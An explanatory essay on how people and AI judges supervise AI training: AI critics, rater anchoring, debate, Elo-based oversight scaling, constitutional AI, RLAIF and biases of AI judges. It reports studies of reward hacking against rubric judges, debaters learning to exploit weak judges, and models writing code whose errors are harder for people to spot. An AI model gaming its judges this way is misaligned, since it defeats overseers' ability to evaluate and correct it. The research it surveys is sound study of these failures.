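AI assistants should save the most time on work that takes a long time to check unaided. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues studied code review in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024). Experienced contractors at OpenAI took a median of about 50 minutes to critique one answer. The researchers followed a 2022 design by William Saunders and co-workers, who had trained a model to read a question and an answer and describe the answer's errors.

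Contractors inserted subtle bugs into ChatGPT's code and described each one, so that the critic would have known errors to find. The same contractors then compared and rated critiques of the altered code without being told who or what had written them. The trained critic, CriticGPT, caught substantially more of these bugs than contractors did. For mistakes ChatGPT had made itself, raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63 per cent of the time.

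CriticGPT also reported bugs that didn't exist. Its longer critiques caught more real problems but also contained more invented ones and more trivial complaints. When contractors started from CriticGPT's draft, they often deleted comments and less often added their own. The resulting critiques were more thorough than the ones people wrote alone and contained fewer invented bugs than CriticGPT's. They caught about as many real bugs as CriticGPT alone, so people mainly helped by removing false alarms.

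Whether checking an AI critic's warnings is a good use of a rater's time depends on how quickly she can dismiss a false alarm. Suppose 20 of 100 chatbot answers contain a serious flaw, and the critic flags 16 of those and 24 of the sound ones, so most of its warnings are false. If each warning takes five minutes to check, she finds 16 of the flawed answers in 3 hours and 20 minutes. Reviewing all 100 answers unaided, at 50 minutes each, would take about 83 hours. But if she believes every warning, she rejects 24 good answers, and training on her labels teaches the chatbot to avoid things that weren't wrong.

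The pattern is similar in scientific reviewing. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale (2026)* reports on a trial at the AAAI-26 conference, where survey respondents preferred AI reviews to human ones on six of nine criteria. But they also thought the AI reviews were more likely to dwell on minor issues and contain technical errors, and 49 per cent agreed that the AI had missed points a human reviewer would probably have caught. These are opinions, perhaps many from people whose own papers were under review, so they don't show how many of the reviews' criticisms were true.

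A persuasive argument is harder to dismiss than an invented bug, because a judge can't test it by running code. In 140 sessions of Rahman's study, a judge started with the right answer and the single adviser argued for the wrong one. The judge kept the right answer in only 49 per cent of them.

### Drifting towards the suggestion

An assistant can also influence a label without arguing for it, because people tend to stay close to the first answer they see, which psychologists call *anchoring*. In *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority (2026)*, four people rated a scientific paper after reading the same AI critique and gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6. The original reviewers, who worked without that critique, had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. With four people, this difference could easily be chance. If it isn't, the critique made the reviewers agree without making them right, and a project that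 monitored agreement would count this as an improvement.

Copying also undermines majority votes. Suppose annotators are right 75 per cent of the time when they judge for themselves, but copy the AI's label in a share s of cases. On a question the AI gets wrong, the share of right labels is

(1 − s) × 0.75

Once people copy more than a third of the time, this falls below one half, and the majority repeats the AI's mistake.

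Some people are better than others at catching an AI's mistakes. In *Bias in the Loop (2025)*, annotators checked labels that an AI had filled in for tables of emissions data. Those who liked AI less were more accurate, mainly because they corrected more of the wrong labels. The accuracy of the AI's labels on the first three screens had no effect on how people handled the next seven, so early mistakes didn't make them more careful.

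A common remedy for over-reliance on AI advice is to have people answer before they see the AI's suggestion. Mitchell and colleagues also propose this for people who supervise agents, and Jain and colleagues cite earlier research in which it reduced over-reliance. But it isn't enough by itself. Everyone in Recchia's first study recorded a guess first, and the probability they gave to the chatbot's answer still rose from 53 to 81 per cent on average. The study had no group that skipped the first guess, so it can't show whether guessing first reduced deference. Recording both answers also gives the developer one label that the AI didn't influence and a way to measure how often people changed their answer to match the AI's.

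Recchia and colleagues also had half the participants read a chatbot-written argument for each answer before they began asking questions. These people moved less towards the chatbot's answer and did better on the questions the chatbot got wrong, though their overall accuracy wasn't significantly higher. Jain's remedy, which is also promising, shows people the evidence without the conclusion. Both remedies give people more to read, so they are better suited to doubtful cases than to every label.

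### When a weaker model plays the judge

Because human judges are slow and costly, many experiments on debate use a weak language model instead of a person. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) is one example, and its title gives the result. Carro and colleagues ran the same debates before human and model judges and got different results. Debate raised the accuracy of GPT-5.2 as a judge from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent, but it made no significant difference to most of the larger models. It lowered the accuracy of Gemma 3, a small open model, from 72.3 to 47.5 per cent.

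The comparison isn't exact, because the larger models already knew most of the answers, while the people had been chosen so that half began with a false belief. Still, a method that works for a weak model may fail for a person, and vice versa. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF (2026)*, in which a weaker model judged the debates used to train a stronger one, notes that the judge and the debaters had similar designs and training data, so a person judging a far more capable machine might fail in different ways. It also warns that debaters will by default learn to exploit the judge unless there are restrictions on what they can do.

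### Can one number describe a judge?

Some researchers use weak models to predict how oversight will work as machines improve. Engels (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, treats oversight as a game between an overseer and a more capable system. Each player has an Elo rating, the kind chess players have, and the overseer wins with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((R_system − R_overseer)/400))

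The Elo rating system is the Bradley–Terry model on a different scale, in which 400 points equal a score gap of about 2.3. A player 400 points behind wins 9 per cent of the time.

A model's rating at oversight can differ from its general rating. Engels assumes that the oversight rating stays flat while a model is too weak to do the task at all, rises in a straight line with general capability, and flattens again once the model has mastered the task. Engels then considers a chain in which trusted models oversee a stronger one, which becomes the overseer of the next. When the stronger model's general rating is 400 points above the overseer's, the estimated chance of successful oversight is 51.7 per cent for debate and 10.0 per cent for spotting a backdoor (a deliberately hidden weakness) in code. Both chances fall as the overseen model gets stronger.

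The two flat stretches make sense for people. For example, someone who can't read Python stays at the bottom however clever she is otherwise. The single rating describes people less well. Jain's assistant was right on 87.7 per cent of all sentences, well ahead of the people who rated them, yet people beat it on the 280 it was unsure about. A single rating would rank the assistant above people on every sentence, so there would seem to be no reason to ask a person about those 280.

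A person's rating also changes with practice, the length of the text and the time available. Wen's judges had three minutes for a passage that takes about a quarter of an hour to read, and they would presumably have earned higher ratings with an hour. If haste lowers a judge's rating by 100 Elo points, her chance of winning an even contest falls from 50 to 36 per cent, although neither she nor the machine has changed in ability. A scaling analysis for human judges would therefore need a separate curve for each time limit.

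## Does replacing human judges with AI judges remove the problem?

If people judge worse when they hurry, a developer could have a language model label the outputs instead. In *AI feedback*, people write principles or a scoring guide, an *AI judge* uses them to label outputs, and the developer trains the machine on those labels just as they would on human labels.

### From principles to labels

*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic used this method to make a chatbot less harmful. The researchers started with a chatbot trained with human feedback only to be helpful, and wrote 16 principles about harm. The chatbot answered prompts designed to provoke harmful replies, then criticised each reply against a randomly chosen principle and rewrote it, repeating this four times per prompt. The researchers then trained a new model on the rewritten replies.

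Next, the new model wrote two replies to each prompt, and an AI judge compared them using one of the principles. One principle was to choose the reply that a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would be more likely to give. The probabilities the judge assigned to the two replies became the label, so an uncertain judgment could be recorded as 60–40. The researchers combined 182,831 of these labels with 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness, trained a reward model on them, and then proceeded as they would with ordinary human feedback.

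Crowdworkers found the chatbot trained on AI labels for harm less harmful than one trained on human labels. But the comparison unfairly favored the AI labels. The annotators who produced the human labels had picked the more harmless reply, which rewarded evasive answers, while the crowdworkers in the final test were told to prefer replies that explained their objections.

In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues at Google (2023) made a closer comparison by training models the same way on either AI or human labels. Human raters preferred the two versions about equally for summaries and helpful dialogue, and rated 88 per cent of replies harmless after AI feedback, compared with 76 per cent after human feedback. The researchers estimated that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human ones. But the raters had the same limits as other human judges, so their roughly equal preference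 doesn't show which model people would prefer after careful thought.

### Rewards that a program can check

Some tasks need no judge because they have an *automatically checkable reward*: a program compares a maths answer with the known solution or runs code against a set of tests. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), a report by the Chinese laboratory StepFun, describes using fixed rules to check logic, code and whether the model followed instructions, and language models to check answers in science and mathematics. For tasks without a checkable answer, a judge trained on preference data estimates how likely a response is to beat a fixed reference response. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) cites reports by DeepSeek and Xiaomi as further signs that large training projects use scoring guides, AI judges and programmed checks.

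In January 2026 Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models and said that Claude uses the document to produce training data, including rankings of possible responses. The company didn't say in the announcement how much ranking people still do.

A program used as a judge checks only what somebody thought to test. When Wen and colleagues rewarded a model for passing the two easiest tests of each problem, the programs it wrote became barely more correct, but errors in them became harder for people to find.

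### Fast and tireless

An AI judge can save a lot of time. In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) found that a small open model, Gemma 4 26B, graded answers to medical questions in about half a second each on one chip. At that rate, it grades 96,000 answers in 14 hours. In *PRIMEAPE*, by Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), human labellers took 12 minutes per comparison, though they also gave written reasons for five separate verdicts. At that pace, 96,000 comparisons would take 19,200 hours, or nearly ten years of full-time work for one person.

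AI judges also tend to reach the same verdict when they repeat a judgment. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 AI judges in March and April 2026 and checked 16 of them for repeatability. Those 16 averaged 0.94 on a set of everyday questions, where 1 means the same verdict every time. Some of this consistency came from the test settings, because the researchers had set the models to vary their output as little as possible.

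But a judge that can read everything may not understand it. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested AI judges on texts averaging about 9,250 tokens, which would take a person roughly half an hour to read. In one task, the judge had to decide whether a long piece of reasoning ended in the correct answer. Judges did better when they were also given reference information. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy rose from 40 to 80 per cent, and that of DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a newer model, rose from 60 to 89 per cent.

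### Biases of its own

Norman and colleagues showed their judges every pair of answers in both orders, so an unbiased judge would pick the first answer half the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro came within 0.2 percentage points of this. Qwen 3 8B was 19 points off, so it chose the answer in one position about 69 per cent of the time. Qwen also had the highest repeatability score in the study, at 0.992, which shows that asking an AI judge the same question twice doesn't reveal a constant error, just as it doesn't with people.

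Position bias also varies with the task. Claude Haiku 4.5 was only 4 points off in Norman's test, but *BayesJudge* (2026) lists 908 pairs of summaries on which the model's verdict changed with the order. In 794 of them, it chose whichever summary came second both times, and in only one did it choose whichever came first both times. Lee and colleagues dealt with position bias by asking about each pair in both orders and averaging the results. A judge that always picks the second answer then produces a 50–50 label, which is useless but doesn't mislead the learner.

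The evidence on whether AI judges favor longer responses is mixed. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between the difference in length and the verdict (below 0.011 for every judge). Mikhailov and colleagues found that ten of their twelve judges chose the longer response more often than people did. The two studies used different models and tasks, and Norman's measure doesn't adjust for quality, so a judge biased toward length could show no correlation if the shorter answers in the test were usually better. Norman and colleagues also used a single prompt and turned off the models' reasoning, and they warn against concluding that the bias has gone.

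In nine of the twelve cases they could test, Mikhailov and colleagues also found that an AI judge was biased towards responses from its own family of models. This matters to any company that uses one of its models to train the next.

Human annotators have biases too, but some of these differ from person to person and partly cancel out. A single AI judge applies the same biases to every label. Suppose it picks the more formal of two equally good answers 52 per cent of the time. Over 182,831 labels, chance would typically move that share by only about 0.12 percentage points, so the reward model can learn the two-point bias almost exactly.

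Using several judges helps only if they make different mistakes. If five judges are each right 80 per cent of the time and err independently, their majority is right 94 per cent of the time. But when Mikhailov and colleagues let their five best judges vote, the group scored 48.9 on a measure of agreement with people, slightly below the best single judge's 49.4. The judges may share many of their mistakes, or the human labels may contain errors that the judges can't predict even by voting.

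### What training does to a judge

Training can also exploit a judge's weak points. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a small model on medical questions, each with a scoring guide. At regular intervals, three frontier models checked the items the AI judge had newly credited. The share of new credits that all three rejected rose from 39 to 65 per cent during training with a weak judge, but stayed between 15 and 21 per cent with a stronger one. The most common mistake was giving full credit to an answer that contained only one of the two things an item required.

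A better judge couldn't fix gaps in the guide itself. Strong AI judges preferred the trained model's answers when they used the guide, but preferred the original model's answers when they didn't. Training had made the answers more complete but less accurate and less concise. The danger of checklists therefore remains even when the judge checks every item.

Plesner and colleagues are more optimistic about cheap judges. They trained models on medical, legal and financial questions and found that the judge agreeing most with frontier models didn't always produce the best model. On average, models trained with Gemma 4 26B as the judge scored within one point of those trained with the best judge and achieved 95 per cent of the available improvement. Grading with Gemma cost almost 99 per cent less than grading with frontier models would have.

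The two studies are compatible, because a cheap judge isn't necessarily weak, and Plesner and colleagues also found that training with a very weak judge made a small model worse. But they picked out Gemma after seeing the results, and they measured success with frontier models that used the same kind of scoring guides. Their test would therefore probably miss anything a guide left out.

### How human limits come back

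The people who write the principles can overlook things. Bai and colleagues admit that they chose their 16 principles ad hoc. When they trained the chatbot for too long, it became preachy and told people who asked about racism or terrorism that they were "valid, valued, and cared for". Rewriting the principles to discourage overreaction seemed to help. Editing a page of principles is much quicker than collecting 180,000 new human judgements, but one badly worded principle can affect thousands of labels.

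Human labels also shape the judge. StepFun trained its judge on preference data, and Bai's reward model still relied on human labels for helpfulness. Any shortcut people took when labeling can pass to the judge, which then applies it consistently.

Developers usually test an AI judge against human labels, even if it learned nothing from people. If those labels are right 80 per cent of the time, a perfect judge of yes/no questions agrees with only 80 per cent of them, because it disagrees whenever the annotator is wrong. A judge that copies all the annotators' mistakes agrees with every label, so a developer who picks the judge with the highest agreement would choose it over the perfect judge, even though it is right only 80 per cent of the time.

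*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) shows how to correct for this when the human error rate is known. If the labels have accuracy h, the judge has accuracy q and their mistakes are independent, then

agreement = qh + (1 − q)(1 − h)

and therefore

q = (agreement + h − 1) / (2h − 1)

The table applies this to labels that are 80 per cent accurate.

| Judge | True accuracy | Agreement with labels | Corrected estimate of accuracy |
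|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100% | 80% | 100% |
| Makes independent mistakes | 80% | 68% | 80% |
| Shares half the annotators' mistakes | 80% | 80% | 100% |
| Copies every label | 80% | 100% | 133% |

The result in the last row is impossible, so the developer can at least tell that something is wrong. The row above it is more dangerous, because a judge that is wrong one time in five looks perfect. Judges and annotators could easily share mistakes if both favour confident or tidy answers.

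Norman's results seem to show a ceiling of this kind. All 21 judges agreed with the labels between 79 and 85 per cent of the time on a benchmark of human preferences, but their scores ranged from 65 to 96 per cent on one with objectively correct answers. Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 3.1 Pro were less than a percentage point apart on the first benchmark and 30 points apart on the second. Errors in the human labels would explain the narrow range on the first benchmark, but so would differences in taste or easy questions that most judges get right.

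Lee and colleagues found that their AI labels matched human ones 78 per cent of the time, slightly more often than people agree with one another on that dataset (73 to 77 per cent). The researchers had kept only the comparisons on which the human annotator was confident, so this doesn't show that the AI was better than a person.

Audits are often too small to settle such questions. For *Beyond Social Pressure* (2026), which tests whether chatbots abandon correct answers under pressure, people checked 152 of the AI judge's verdicts. Only 30 of these had labels from two people, who agreed at a kappa of 0.395. If the two possible verdicts were about equally common, that kappa has a margin of error of roughly 0.3 either way. Plesner and colleagues had two experts check 50 verdicts by one of their frontier models, and the experts found no mistakes. But if a judge errs 5 per cent of the time, a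 check of 50 verdicts would still find no mistakes about one time in 13.

An auditor has to check about 300 verdicts to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one example of an error that occurs in 1 per cent of them. If the texts are as long as those in Chen's benchmark, this takes around 145 hours of reading, and she still has to recognise the error when she reaches it.

### Where should people spend their time?

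Bai and colleagues argue for using less human supervision but making it better and easier to understand. People can read a list of principles and object to any of them, whereas tens of thousands of private labels are too many to read and summarise. Anthropic similarly argues that its new constitution lets outsiders tell which of Claude's behaviours are intended. Under this approach, people write the principles, audit the results and leave routine labelling to AI.

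The opposing view is that questions of value need direct human judgement, because there is no answer key to check the AI against. Lee and colleagues come close to this view in their discussion of ethics. They warn that AI feedback can pass on a model's biases, and they would treat labels from carefully trained human experts as the gold standard in fields such as medicine, law and employment.

*PrivacyAlign* (2026) offers some support for keeping people involved. The researchers and AI judges each assessed whether an assistant's replies had leaked private information. Agreement between them rose from a kappa of 0.45 to 0.59 when the AI judges also saw how human annotators had labelled the replies, including the one being judged. The annotators had evidently noticed things that the models missed. But the test covered only 60 replies, and a judge that had seen the annotators' labels could partly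 copy them.

The lack of an answer key is also a problem for human judgement. If someone scores one request 0 for harm and a similar one 100, no external standard can show which score she meant. Ghafouri and colleagues say their doubts about whether ratings reflect real preferences also apply to constitutional AI, so replacing the human annotator with an AI doesn't remove those doubts.

Principles can also hide disagreement. When 3,000 annotators disagree about a political answer, their separate labels show it. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) lists two lead authors, three other named people, "several Claude models" and many other contributors. Anthropic consulted outside experts, but a document can still have only one wording, and Bai and colleagues themselves thought a wider group should rewrite such principles.

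For questions with a checkable answer, the case for human labelling is weak if people examine the checks. For questions of value, AI judges still depend on people, because principles have to come from somebody's judgement of particular cases. It may be better to ask people fewer questions and give them longer to answer. A project that collects 100,000 comparisons at three minutes each uses 5,000 hours of labelling. In the same time, people could judge 5,000 cases at an hour each, and an AI judge could use those as examples for the rest. Lee and colleagues found no benefit from combining AI and human labels, but they used existing human labels and didn't test judgements made this slowly.
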